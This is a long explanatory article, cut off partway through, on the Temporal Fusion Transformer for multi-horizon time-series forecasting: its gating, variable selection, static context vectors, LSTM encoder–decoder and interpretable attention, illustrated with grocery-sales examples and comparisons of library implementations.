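# The Temporal Fusion Transformer: how it forecasts several horizons at once, and how much training data it needs

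## What problem is the Temporal Fusion Transformer meant to solve?

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) is a neural network that forecasts a quantity at many future time steps at once, a task called multi-horizon forecasting. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters gradually until the function's output on past data is close to what happened. Lim, Arık and colleagues introduced the TFT in December 2019 in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*. Bryan Lim, of the University of Oxford, did the work as an intern at Google Cloud AI, where his co-authors Sercan Arık, Nicolas Loeff and Tomas Pfister were based.

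### A shop with 90 days of records

A grocery chain may want to forecast how much of each product each of its shops will sell on each of the next 30 days, using the last 90 days of records. Lim and colleagues set up this task with public data from the grocery chain Corporación Favorita. They treat each pairing of a product with a shop as a separate series, giving more than 135,000 series. The target, or variable to forecast, is the logarithm of daily sales. The 90 days are the look-back window. The horizon, written τ, is the number of days from today to the day being forecast, and it runs from 1 to a maximum τ_max of 30.

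Past sales are only part of what the chain has on file. Any other input is a covariate, and covariates differ in when their values become available:

| Input | Symbol | Available when the forecast starts | Examples from the grocery data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | y | past values | daily sales |
| Observed input | z | past values | number of transactions, oil price |
| Known future input | x | past and future values | day of the week, holidays, promotions |
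| Static covariate | s | one value that never changes | item number, product class, city of the shop |

How a variable is classified depends as much on the business as on the variable itself. A promotion counts as a known future input only if someone has planned it by the day of the forecast. Lim and colleagues also treat a flag for whether a day has any data as a known future input, which is reasonable for a planned closure but less so for an accidental gap in the records.

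With these symbols the task fits in one line. It is the first equation of the 2019 paper, with each window spelled out and the label for the individual series left off:

$$\hat{y}(q,t,\tau) = f_q\big(\tau;\; y_{t-k},\dots,y_t;\; z_{t-k},\dots,z_t;\; x_{t-k},\dots,x_{t+\tau};\; s\big)$$

The left side is the forecast for one series, made on day t for τ days later, at the quantile q (explained below). On the right, the model f_q takes the horizon τ, the target's values over a look-back window of length k, the observed inputs over the same window, the known inputs, and the static covariates of the series. Most importantly, the subscripts show that the target values y and observed inputs z stop at day t, while the known inputs x continue to day t + τ.

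### Why forecast quantiles?

A 90% quantile forecast is a number that sales should have a 90% chance of falling below. For each of the 30 days, TFT forecasts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. A single best guess would serve the shop badly because understocking and overstocking cost different amounts. Suppose each unit the shop runs short loses 9 cents of profit, and each unsold unit wastes 1 cent. If p is the chance that demand exceeds the stock, adding one more unit gains 9p cents on average and loses 1 − p cents, so it is worth adding units until p drops to 0.1. The best stock level is therefore the 90% quantile, which could be far from the average of likely sales.

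*A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) gives unequal costs as the standard example of a decision that needs more than a mean. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the same need outside retail, in hospitals that must plan capacity for an uncertain number of cases and in financial risk management, where the tail of the distribution matters more than its centre.

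### Iterated and direct forecasting

The oldest way to reach day 30 is to build a model that forecasts one day ahead and run it 30 times. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, give the general formula. With d for the number of past values that the model takes in, the first two steps are

$$\hat{y}_{t+1}=\hat{f}(y_t,\dots,y_{t-d+1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+2}=\hat{f}(\hat{y}_{t+1},y_t,\dots,y_{t-d+2}).$$

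Iterated, or recursive, forecasting uses the first forecast as an input to the second, and so on. If the model takes the last d values as inputs, all its inputs beyond horizon d are forecasts, so an error on the first day can spread through the whole month.

DeepAR, developed at Amazon by Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), is a neural network that forecasts one step at a time. To forecast a month of daily values, it outputs a probability distribution for the next day's value. The program draws a random number from that distribution, feeds it back into the network as though it were a real observation, and moves on to the following day. Each run produces one possible month, and the user can take quantiles across many runs for any day or for the monthly total.

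A direct forecaster predicts all 30 days together, without feeding any prediction back in as input. Papers use the word "direct" differently. Ben Taieb and colleagues reserve it for 30 separate models, one per horizon, and call a single model with 30 outputs "multi-input multi-output". Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, call the single model "multi-step". Lim and colleagues count any model as direct if it learns to output several horizons without feedback, which includes TFT, a single network for all horizons. The forecaster of Wen and colleagues is also direct in this sense, and it combined direct output with quantiles two years before TFT. The approach is now common. All nine networks in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) output every horizon in one pass.

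The usual argument for direct forecasting is that it avoids the build-up of errors, but the evidence that it is more accurate is mixed. Ben Taieb and colleagues found that multi-output methods forecast best on the 111 series of a forecasting competition, but they also list earlier studies that contradict one another. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, trained very small direct and iterated networks, 50 times each, to forecast two steps ahead on a standard benchmark series. The iterated networks had the lower test error, though their results varied more from run to run. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, used weekly counts of four diseases in Japan to compare a one-week-ahead model, run forward by simulation, with an ensemble of three TFTs. The iterated model's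 error score was 0.6% to 1.0% lower, but Huang could distinguish the gap from zero for only one of the four diseases. The two models differ in much besides the strategy, so this result doesn't show that iteration is better, but it is evidence against the view that feeding forecasts back always ruins accuracy.

The better reason for TFT's design is that some covariates are not known in advance. To forecast sales on day 2, a one-day-ahead model that uses transaction counts needs the count for day 1, which is not yet known. DeepAR avoids the problem by restricting its inputs. Salinas and colleagues assume that every covariate is known throughout the forecast period, so the model can use promotions but not transactions. Otherwise, the forecaster must either predict transactions with a second model, whose errors then enter the sales forecast, or make up the missing values. Lim and colleagues did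 the latter when they ran iterated models on the grocery data, filling each unknown input with its last available value. If the records end on a busy Saturday, the model receives that Saturday's transaction count for every day of the following month. A direct model doesn't need future values of these inputs, since z stops at day t in the formula above.

Direct forecasting has its own drawbacks. The multi-step networks that Wolff and colleagues trained on 12 steps could not forecast a thirteenth, whereas an iterated model can keep forecasting further steps. Adding up daily quantiles also doesn't give the monthly quantile. The sum of 30 daily 90% quantiles is usually well above the 90% quantile of the month's total, because demand is rarely unusually high on all 30 days. A chain that orders once a month needs the quantile of the total, which DeepAR's simulated months provide and TFT's output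 does not.

### Some machine learning that TFT builds on

TFT includes a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which works through a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called its memory. At each step it computes three more lists, called gates, with entries between 0 and 1. The forget gate multiplies the old memory, so an entry near 0 erases the corresponding number and an entry near 1 keeps it. The input gate sets how much new information to add, and the output gate sets how much of the memory to pass on to the rest of the network. The updated memory is $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, where $f_t$ and $i_t$ are the forget and input gates, $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new information, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Earlier recurrent networks retained information poorly over many steps, but in an LSTM it can survive when the forget gate stays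 near 1. It can still fade, and Wen and colleagues warn of memory loss when a pattern repeats only once a year.

Attention offers a shorter route to the distant past. It is the main ingredient of the Transformer, the network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built for translation and from which TFT has its name. For every time step the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To get the result for one step, it compares that step's query with the keys of the other steps, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high sum means a good match. The sums then become weights, and the result is the weighted average of the values:

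$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$ keeps long queries and keys from producing extreme scores. In the shop's case, training might produce a query for next Saturday that matches the keys of earlier Saturdays, whose values would then dominate the average. Attention can use data from a Saturday four weeks back in one operation, whereas an LSTM would have to carry it through 28 updates.

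Softmax turns scores into weights by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, $w_j = e^{a_j}/\sum_m e^{a_m}$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and sum to one, so one can grow only if others shrink. Softmax is one option; *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also describes experiments with sigmoid weights, which don't have this constraint. TFT uses softmax in its attention layer and again to weight its input variables. Because the weights add up to one, it is tempting to read them as shares of importance.

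Each training sample is a window from a past series, here 90 days of history and the 30 days that followed, so that the network's forecast can be compared with actual sales. Sliding the window along by a day gives another sample. A year of daily sales gives 246 windows of 120 days, but consecutive windows share 119 days, so they contain much less information than 246 independent samples would. Lim and colleagues trained on 450,000 windows of the grocery data.

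All these windows go into one network, so TFT is a global model, meaning a single model that learns from many series together. A local approach fits a separate model to each series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, argue that the weakness of the local approach is sample size, because even a simple model overfits one short series, learning accidents of the past that will not recur. Pooling the series enlarges the sample. They also prove that a single global function can reproduce whatever forecasts a set of local models would make, even if the series are not similar, though the proof does not show that training will find that function. TFT's static covariates let its one network treat milk in one city differently from batteries in another.

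### Two aims, and a question about data

Lim and colleagues wanted to forecast accurately from the full mixture of inputs in the table above. They argued that earlier networks either assumed that all covariates were known into the future or made poor use of static ones, and that a network designed to handle each type would forecast better. They also wanted the model to be interpretable, so that a user could see which variables and which past days a forecast draws on. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a finished model from outside, ignore the order of time steps in their usual form, so the team built weights into the network that people could inspect directly.

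TFT has many parts and therefore many parameters, so it is commonly thought to need a large training set. *Chain-structured neural architecture search for financial time series forecasting* (2024), a typical source for this view, reports that TFT, trained to predict one of two outcomes, gave the same answer for every input, and attributes this largely to a lack of data. That may be right, but a model will also give the same answer every time when the inputs contain nothing that predicts the outcome, and more data of the same kind would not fix that. A better test keeps the test period fixed and changes only the amount of training data. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports such a test on building occupancy, with training periods from one week to nine months. Given plenty of data, TFT roughly matched models that had already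 trained on large collections of other series.

TFT's designers had small datasets in mind. They added gates that can switch off parts of the network, partly because simpler models can do better when data are scarce or noisy. This conflicts with the common view that TFT needs a lot of data. How much data does TFT need before it forecasts better than a simpler model, and when it fails on a small dataset, is the dataset's size the cause? These are empirical questions.

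## How does the network choose among its inputs?

TFT's first stages reduce all the data about a day to one vector of d numbers, where d is the state size. Every later layer works with vectors of this length. In the grocery data, each past day has 11 inputs that change over time: log sales, transactions, the oil price, promotions, and seven that describe the calendar, holidays and whether the day has any data. A future day has only the eight inputs known in advance. Each series also has nine static covariates. Lim and colleagues tried state sizes from 10 to 320 and chose 240 for the grocery data.

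### Turning categories and numbers into vectors

Some inputs are categories, such as a product number, and others are quantities, such as the oil price. TFT has an embedding for each categorical variable, which is a table with one row of d numbers for every possible category. It represents a product by looking up that product's row. The rows start out random and are trained with the rest of the network, so products that sell in similar ways can end up with similar rows.

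A quantity x needs no table. TFT multiplies it by a list of d weights and adds a second list of d numbers:

$$\xi = x\,w + b$$

In mlverse's open-source version of TFT for the programming language R, *R/tft-layers.R* (2022), each numeric variable has its own w and b, which stay the same at every time step. Lim and colleagues first rescale each quantity to have mean zero and standard deviation one, because otherwise a variable recorded in thousands would outweigh one recorded in tens.

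The choice between the two routes can matter because the vector for a numeric input x moves along a straight line as x grows, whereas training can place the rows of an embedding anywhere. Lim and colleagues treat the day of the week as a category in the grocery data but as a number in their electricity data, which hold the hourly consumption of 370 customers. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, the numeric route puts these neighbouring days as far apart as possible, and later layers have to correct for this. The hours on either side of midnight have the same problem. An embedding avoids it, but the network then has to learn a separate row for each of the seven days, with no prior information about which days are alike.

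Embedding tables can also be large. MathWorks' *Interpretable Time Series Forecasting Using a Temporal Fusion Transformer*, a worked example on the electricity data, uses d = 160, so the table for 370 customers holds 59,200 numbers. A row changes only when its category appears in a training window, so a rare category's row depends on very few examples. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn that embeddings can overfit rare categories. Their *OmniTFT*, which adapts TFT to forecast the vital signs and laboratory results of intensive-care patients, shrinks embeddings by an amount that depends on how often the category occurs.

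### The gated linear unit

At this point each past day in the grocery data has 11 vectors of 240 numbers. TFT processes them with a block that it reuses all over the network, and the core of that block is the gated linear unit (GLU). Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, gave the unit its name and used it to predict the next word in a text. For an input vector γ,

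$$\text{GLU}(\gamma)=\sigma(W_4\gamma+b_4)\odot(W_5\gamma+b_5), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The W's are matrices, or tables of weights, and the b's are lists of numbers; training sets all of them. Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones. The right-hand factor is the content the unit could pass on. The left-hand factor is the gate, a list of d numbers that scale the content as an LSTM's gates do, using the same function σ.

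The content is a weighted sum with no curve applied to it, which helps training. Training works backwards from the forecast error, and at each layer it multiplies the correction by the slope of that layer's function. An older kind of gate passes the content through tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. At an input of 2, the slope of tanh is only about 0.07, so a few such layers in a row would leave almost no correction for the earliest layers. Dauphin and colleagues point out that the GLU has a path on which only the gate scales the correction, so an open gate lets most of it through. On two large collections of text, their networks with GLUs trained faster and reached a lower error than otherwise similar networks with the tanh gate.

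### The gated residual network

TFT wraps the GLU in a gated residual network (GRN). The block takes a main input a and, optionally, a context vector c:

$$\begin{aligned}
\eta_2 &= \text{ELU}(W_2 a + W_3 c + b_2)\\
\eta_1 &= W_1\eta_2 + b_1\\
\text{GRN}(a,c) &= \text{LayerNorm}\big(a+\text{GLU}(\eta_1)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line combines the input with the context and applies the exponential linear unit (ELU). This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number x into $e^x-1$, which never falls below −1. Without a nonlinear function here, the first two lines would reduce to a single weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. If a block has no context, c is zero.

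The second line is another weighted sum, whose result goes into the GLU. The third line adds the original input a to the GLU's output. Because of this addition, called a skip connection, the layers in between only have to learn a correction to a, and they leave a unchanged if the correction is zero.

Layer normalisation comes last. It subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. This stops vectors from growing or shrinking as they pass through many blocks.

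Training adds one more step, dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Lim and colleagues apply it to η₁, just before the gate, so the skip connection still carries the complete input during training. In their best models, dropout removed 10% of the entries for the grocery and electricity datasets and 30% for the other two, road traffic and stock-market volatility. Dropout is off when the trained network forecasts.

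Suppose that, for one entry of the vector, the input a is 1.5, the content inside the GLU is 2, and the pre-activation (the weighted sum that goes into σ) is −4. The gate is then 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018, so the GLU adds only 0.018 × 2 = 0.036 and the entry rises slightly, from 1.5 to 1.536. If the pre-activation were 0, the gate would be 0.5 and the entry 2.5, and if it were +4, the gate would be 0.982 and the entry about 3.46.

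A closed gate almost removes its layer's contribution, which Lim and colleagues describe as skipping the layer. The gate never reaches exactly zero, and the computer still does all the arithmetic, so closing it saves no time. Layer normalisation still applies, so the block returns a rescaled copy of its input. The copy is nearly exact if an earlier block has already normalised the input and the learned scaling is mild. Because the gate depends on the block's input, it can be open for one shop and closed for another. It stays closed on all data only if training finds weights that keep its pre-activation well below zero for every input.

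### Would gates help with a small dataset?

Lim and colleagues added the gates partly for small or noisy datasets, since nobody knows in advance how much nonlinear processing a dataset needs. If many gates close, most of TFT's blocks do little more than copy their inputs, and the network behaves like a much shallower one. The researchers hoped this would let one design suit very different datasets.

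This is a design intention, though descriptions of the model often present it as an established property. The *TFT* documentation for Nixtla's popular forecasting library, for example, describes the GRN as able to accommodate datasets of different sizes. The gating may not always work, because the network has to learn the gates' own weights from the same small dataset. In a GRN without context, the GLU accounts for half of the block's weights, because its two matrices are as large as the two in the layers before it. Closing a gate does not in itself lower the training error, and if opening one helps the network fit noise in the training data, training will tend to open it.

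Dauphin and colleagues had a similar result on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, where their gated network overfitted and an LSTM did not. They concluded that their network was better suited to larger problems. It was a language model built from convolutions, which are sliding weighted sums, so the result doesn't carry over directly to TFT, but it does show that a network full of GLUs can still overfit. There is little evidence from TFT itself. When Lim and colleagues removed the gates, accuracy fell most on the volatility data, the smallest of their four datasets, but that dataset still had about 100,000 training windows, so someone with 2,000 can't conclude much from the result.

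### Weighting the variables

The variable selection network merges a day's vectors into one. Write $\xi_t^{(j)}$ for the vector of variable j on day t, and $\Xi_t$ for all m of these vectors laid end to end. For a past day in the grocery data, $\Xi_t$ has 11 × 240 = 2,640 entries. TFT then computes

$$\begin{aligned}
v_t &= \text{Softmax}\big(\text{GRN}_v(\Xi_t, c_s)\big)\\
\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)} &= \text{GRN}_j\big(\xi_t^{(j)}\big)\\
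\tilde{\xi}_t &= \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_t^{(j)}\,\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, one GRN takes all the inputs for the day, together with a context vector $c_s$ that describes the series. It produces one score per variable, and softmax turns the scores into weights. In the second line, each variable's vector goes through its own GRN, which is the same on every day. The third line multiplies each processed vector by its weight and adds the results into a single vector of length $d$.

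The GRN in the first line needs an adjustment that the published equations leave out. Its skip connection should add the input to the output, but here the input has 2,640 entries and the output has 11. The mlverse code and Google Research's own 2024 code both put a linear layer on the skip path that reduces the input to 11 entries.

Here is a small example with three inputs and d = 2. The processed vectors are invented.

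| Input | Processed vector | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sales | (2, −2) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Promotion | (0.5, 4) | 1 | 0.24 |
| Oil price | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.09 |

The first entry of the result is 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 0.5 − 0.09 × 1, or about 1.4. The same sum for the second entry gives about −0.3. The day's vector is therefore (1.4, −0.3), and most of it comes from past sales.

The scores depend on the day's data, so the weights can differ from day to day and from shop to shop. Suppose a big promotion raises the second score from 1 to 3 and leaves the other two unchanged. The promotion's weight rises to 0.71, and the weight of past sales falls from 0.67 to 0.26.

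TFT has separate selection networks for past inputs, future inputs and static covariates. A promotion can therefore have one weight in the history and a different one in the plan for next week. The weights within each network sum to one, so a weight of 0.2 among eight future inputs is not directly comparable to 0.2 among 11 past inputs.

### How selective is the selection?

"Selection" overstates what these equations do, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Every variable contributes something to the sum. Every variable also affects the weights of all the others, because the GRN that produces the scores takes all of $\Xi_t$ as input. A noisy input with a tiny weight could therefore still change the relative weights of past sales and promotions. Users can't stop collecting a low-weight input without retraining the network.

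It gets harder for one variable to stand out as the number of inputs grows. If all the other scores are equal, a variable among 11 inputs needs a score about 2.3 higher than the rest to take half of the total weight. Among 172 inputs, its score must be about 5.1 higher. Xu and colleagues worked at about this scale, with hospital data that include 172 laboratory results. They argue that plain TFT's selection scores can be unstable when patients switch between stable and unstable states, so they replaced its selection step with a hierarchical one that steers the model towards informative groups of variables. Their model's average error for heart rate and blood pressure was nearly 70% lower than plain TFT's. It's hard to say how much of this improvement comes from the new selection step, because they also changed the embeddings, the attention and the way they sample training windows.

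The equations imply that with only two inputs, the network can switch between just two settings of the weights, unless the inputs' scores are nearly tied. The GRN that produces the scores ends in layer normalisation, which subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. With two scores, this gives 1 and −1 whether they were far apart or fairly close, and softmax turns those values into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The learned scaling can shift these figures, but it doesn't let the network move smoothly between the two settings.

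This may be happening in an example from the forecasting library Darts. Darts' *Temporal Fusion Transformer* trains the model on monthly ice cream sales with two known future inputs, the sine and cosine of the month's position in the year. The reported weights are 89.8% for the cosine and 10.2% for the sine, close to what the normalisation would produce by itself, so the ratio is weak evidence about ice cream sales. If the model had only one input, its weight would be 1 whatever the data.

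### One name, several networks

Software libraries differ in how they build these parts. PyTorch Forecasting's *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.models.temporal_fusion_transformer._tft* lists its departures from the 2019 design. It doesn't pass embeddings through a separate GRN and calls this step redundant, presumably because training can already set an embedding's rows to any values, so a further transformation adds little. For quantities, it starts with vectors of eight numbers by default and interpolates them to length d, which saves parameters.

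The default state size also varies. It is 16 in PyTorch Forecasting and 128 in Nixtla's library, while Lim and colleagues used between 160 and 320 for their best models. Two experiments that use "TFT" with default settings may therefore involve networks of very different sizes, which matters a good deal when estimating how much data the model needs.

### What the static covariates control

Static covariates never change, so TFT handles them once per series. They go through their own selection network, which works as above but without $c_s$, since that vector comes from the static covariates in the first place. The result is a single vector ζ that describes the series. Four separate GRNs, with the same structure but different weights, then turn ζ into four context vectors:

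| Context vector | Where it enters | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| $c_s$ | the GRNs that score past and future inputs | which inputs count for this series |
| $c_c$ | the LSTM's memory before the first day of the window | what the LSTM starts out remembering |
| $c_h$ | the LSTM's output state before the first day | how the LSTM treats the first day |
| $c_e$ | a GRN after the LSTM, at every time step | how the network interprets each day's pattern |

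*Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Arik and Pfister, 2021) gives an example of why this is useful. A rural shop may be busiest at weekends, while a shop in the city centre is busiest after working hours. With $c_s$ the network can give the day of the week more weight for the rural shop. The context enters the scoring GRN as the term $W_3c$, before the ELU, so it can push some entries into the range where the ELU is nearly flat and others into the range where it is linear. The shop's location can therefore change how strongly the scores react to the day's inputs, as well as shifting the scores by a fixed amount.

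A simpler method, used in the forecaster of Wen and colleagues, is to copy the static covariates into the inputs of every time step. In TFT, copies of a covariate such as the shop's city would take weight away from sales and promotions on each day. TFT avoids this by keeping the static covariates separate, which also lets it use the same information at several depths of the network.

When a dataset has no static covariates, PyTorch Forecasting sets ζ to zero. The four GRNs still produce context vectors, but these are the same for every series, so they act as extra learned constants. Separately, the mlverse code creates only three of the four context vectors, $c_s$, $c_c$ and $c_h$. It defines the layer that would use $c_e$, but its main model leaves that layer out.

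For a grocery series with static covariates, the network now has 120 vectors of length d, one for each of the 90 past days and 30 future days. The LSTM reads them in order, starting from $c_c$ and $c_h$.

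## How do recurrent layers and attention produce a forecast for every horizon?

Each vector from variable selection describes a single day. A forecast for day 12 should also draw on recent sales, similar days further back and the plans for the days in between. TFT combines information across days with recurrent layers and then with attention. A final linear layer turns the vector for each future day into quantiles.

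### One LSTM for the past and one for the future

TFT runs one LSTM, the encoder, over the past days in order. By the day of the forecast, the encoder's memory and output state summarise the look-back window. A second LSTM with its own weights, the decoder, starts from that summary and runs over the future days. In the grocery data, the encoder takes 90 steps and the decoder 30. Together they produce a vector φ(t, n) for each past and future day, where t is the day of the forecast and n is the number of days after it, with negative values for days before it.

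The decoder receives only the known future inputs, never a sales figure, whether real or forecast. Unlike DeepAR, it passes only its memory and output state from one day to the next. A bad forecast for day 1 therefore can't worsen the forecast for day 2, even though the decoder runs day by day.

The decoder accepts any input that the user labels as known. *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting* (2026) applies TFT to the hourly electricity demand of buildings and treats the weather that instruments later recorded as a known input. A building manager would have only a weather forecast, so the model's errors would probably be larger in daily use than in such a test.

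The model uses LSTMs because the meaning of a single value depends on the values around it. Sales of 40 could be a peak, a dip or one day of a steady rise, and an LSTM's output can reflect the difference. An earlier Transformer for time series picked up local patterns with a convolution, which slides one filter along the whole series. Lim and colleagues argue that this may not suit data where some inputs, such as transactions, are available only for past days. Two LSTMs with separate weights can treat the past and the future differently.

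### Order without a positional encoding

Attention does not account for order. The attention weight from one day to another depends only on the contents of their two vectors, so shuffling the 90 past vectors would leave the weighted average unchanged. To distinguish positions, the Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues adds a different list of numbers, called a positional encoding, to the input vector at each position. In TFT, Lim and colleagues replace this encoding with an LSTM because its output on a given day depends on all the days before it and on their order. Two days with identical inputs will therefore generally have different output vectors.

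No layer of TFT takes the horizon τ as an input, although the formula for the forecasting task lists it as one. The decoder's vector for day 12 differs from its vector for day 5 because the decoder has taken more steps and the calendar inputs are different. Darts has an option that adds each day's relative position as an input. This helps people who have no known future inputs, since the Darts model needs at least one to run.

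An LSTM usually starts with its memory and output state at zero, but TFT's encoder starts with them set to the context vectors $c_c$ and $c_h$. On the first day of the window, the forget gate scales $c_c$ as it would any older memory, and $c_h$ helps to set the gates. Two shops with the same sales that day can therefore end the day with different memories. The difference may not last. If the forget gate stays at 0.95, about 1% of the starting memory remains after 90 days, compared with about 40% at 0.99.

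Lim and colleagues point out that other sequence models could replace the LSTM. Nixtla's version offers the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler recurrent layer, as an alternative. PyTorch Forecasting's documentation describes two LSTM layers as mostly optimal, while Darts, which adapts that library's code, describes one as a good default.

### Using the static covariates again

TFT next adds the LSTM's output to the vector that went into the LSTM, with a gate on the output, and then combines the result with static information:

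$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde{\phi}(t,n) &= \text{LayerNorm}\big(\tilde{\xi}_{t+n}+\text{GLU}(\phi(t,n))\big)\\
\theta(t,n) &= \text{GRN}\big(\tilde{\phi}(t,n),\,c_e\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, a closed gate leaves each day with little more than its original vector $\tilde{\xi}_{t+n}$. If the gate closed on every day, TFT would lose most of its information about the order of the days, except what the calendar inputs provide.

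The second line is static enrichment. One GRN, with the same weights on every day, processes each vector together with the context vector $c_e$. Because this happens after the LSTM, the static information can't fade over the window. Lim and colleagues give the example of genetic information that affects the risk of a disease. The same rise in blood pressure might require different forecasts depending on the patient's genes, and static enrichment lets the network account for this at each time step.

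### Attention with shared values

Attention can use past data only from within the look-back window. The 90-day grocery window is therefore too short to include last year's sales, which Arik and Pfister mention as something TFT can focus on directly.

Let Θ be a matrix with one row for each of the N days in the window, past and future, where each row is the enriched vector θ(t, n). A Transformer normally runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, so that each can pick out a different pattern. Head h has its own matrices for making queries and keys from Θ, and its attention weights are

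$$A_h=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(\Theta W_Q^{(h)})(\Theta W_K^{(h)})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{attn}}}\right).$$

Row i of $A_h$ holds the weights that day i gives to all the days. In a standard Transformer each head also has its own matrix $W_V^{(h)}$ for making values. The layer lays the results of all the heads end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix $W_H$. Cutting $W_H$ into one block per head gives the same calculation as a sum over the $m_H$ heads:

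$$\text{MultiHead}=\sum_{h=1}^{m_H} A_h\,\Theta\,W_V^{(h)}W_H^{(h)}$$

The heads' weights for day j don't combine into a single measure of how much that day contributed to the forecast for day i, because each head applies its weight to a different transformation of day j's vector. Suppose one head gives day j a weight of 0.7 and another gives it 0.1, an average of 0.4. If the day's value is 10 in the first head and −70 in the second, its total contribution is 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × (−70) = 0, even though its average weight is large.

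TFT makes two changes. All heads share one value matrix $W_V$, and the layer averages their results instead of laying them end to end:

$$\text{InterpretableMultiHead}=\Big(\frac{1}{m_H}\sum_{h=1}^{m_H}A_h\Big)\Theta\,W_V W_H=\tilde{A}\,\Theta\,W_V W_H$$

The layer must both share values across heads and average the heads' outputs for one matrix $\tilde{A}$ to hold all the attention weights it uses. With shared values but no averaging, each head would still have its own block of $W_H$, so the attention weights could not be factored out of the sum over heads.

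Here is an example with two heads and three days, where each value is a single number:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared value | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| Weights of head 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14 |
| Weights of head 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 26 |
| Average weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 |

Averaging the two results, 14 and 26, gives 20, and so does applying the average weights directly. The average weights don't show that the heads had different weights, since two heads that both had weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would have the same average. But the forecast would also be the same, because only the average enters the rest of the network.

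Several attention heads can still capture more than a single head can. One head might give more weight to the same weekday in earlier weeks while another gives more weight to the last few days, and their average covers both. Lim and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged.

Because the heads share their values, TFT's attention layer can transfer less information from each past day than a standard layer can. TFT sets the length of each query, key and value to $d/m_H$, which is 40 for a state size of 160 and four heads. A standard layer would pass four different lists of 40 numbers from each day, one per head, while TFT passes a single list of 40. With PyTorch Forecasting's default state size of 16 and four heads, that list has only four numbers. Sharing also reduces the number of weights in the layer, from 102,400 to 64,000 at a state size of 160.

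### What the mask rules out

TFT sets an attention weight to zero whenever it would connect a day to a later one. A program can do this by subtracting a huge number from the score before the softmax. PyTorch Forecasting uses a billion by default. The exponential of the resulting score is practically zero, and the remaining weights still add up to one.

As a result, the forecast for day 1 cannot use a promotion that the chain has already planned for day 5. The decoder can't supply this information either, because it runs forwards and hasn't reached day 5 when it produces the vector for day 1. This matches the formula for the task, in which the known inputs stop at day t + τ, the day being forecast. The restriction could still hurt accuracy if shoppers put off buying on Monday because they expect a promotion on Friday.

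A language model needs a mask during training because it could otherwise copy the next word instead of predicting it. TFT's future vectors contain no sales figures to copy, so its mask is more of a design choice. The mask guarantees that changing the plan for day 5 does not affect the forecasts for days 1 to 4. According to a comment in PyTorch Forecasting's code, looking ahead can be valuable when the information is already available, and the library lets users turn off this part of the mask. Darts has a similar setting. A user can also keep the mask and add a known input, such as the number of days until the next promotion, so that Monday's data includes the relevant part of Friday's plan.

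Versions of TFT also differ in whether a day can give weight to itself. Lim and colleagues describe the mask as restricting each day to the ones before it, but their formula sets only the weights on later days to zero, and the code from Google Research does the same. PyTorch Forecasting and, by default, Darts also exclude the day itself. The forecast loses little, because the day's own vector still reaches the output through a skip connection. But the attention weights change. With the stricter mask, all the weight for day 1 falls on the past, while the original version lets some fall on day 1 itself, so attention plots from different libraries may not be directly comparable.

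NVIDIA's *Temporal Fusion Transformer for PyTorch* handles missing data by masking it in the attention layer or giving it a special embedding. Lim and colleagues filled missing days in the grocery data with the last available observation. Filled values are indistinguishable from real ones unless another input to the network marks the gap, as their "open" flag does.

### From attention to quantiles

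Write β(t, n) for the attention layer's output on day n. Three more steps follow:

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta(t,n) &= \text{LayerNorm}\big(\theta(t,n)+\text{GLU}(\beta(t,n))\big)\\
\psi(t,n) &= \text{GRN}\big(\delta(t,n)\big)\\
\tilde{\psi}(t,n) &= \text{LayerNorm}\big(\tilde{\phi}(t,n)+\text{GLU}(\psi(t,n))\big)
\end{aligned}$$

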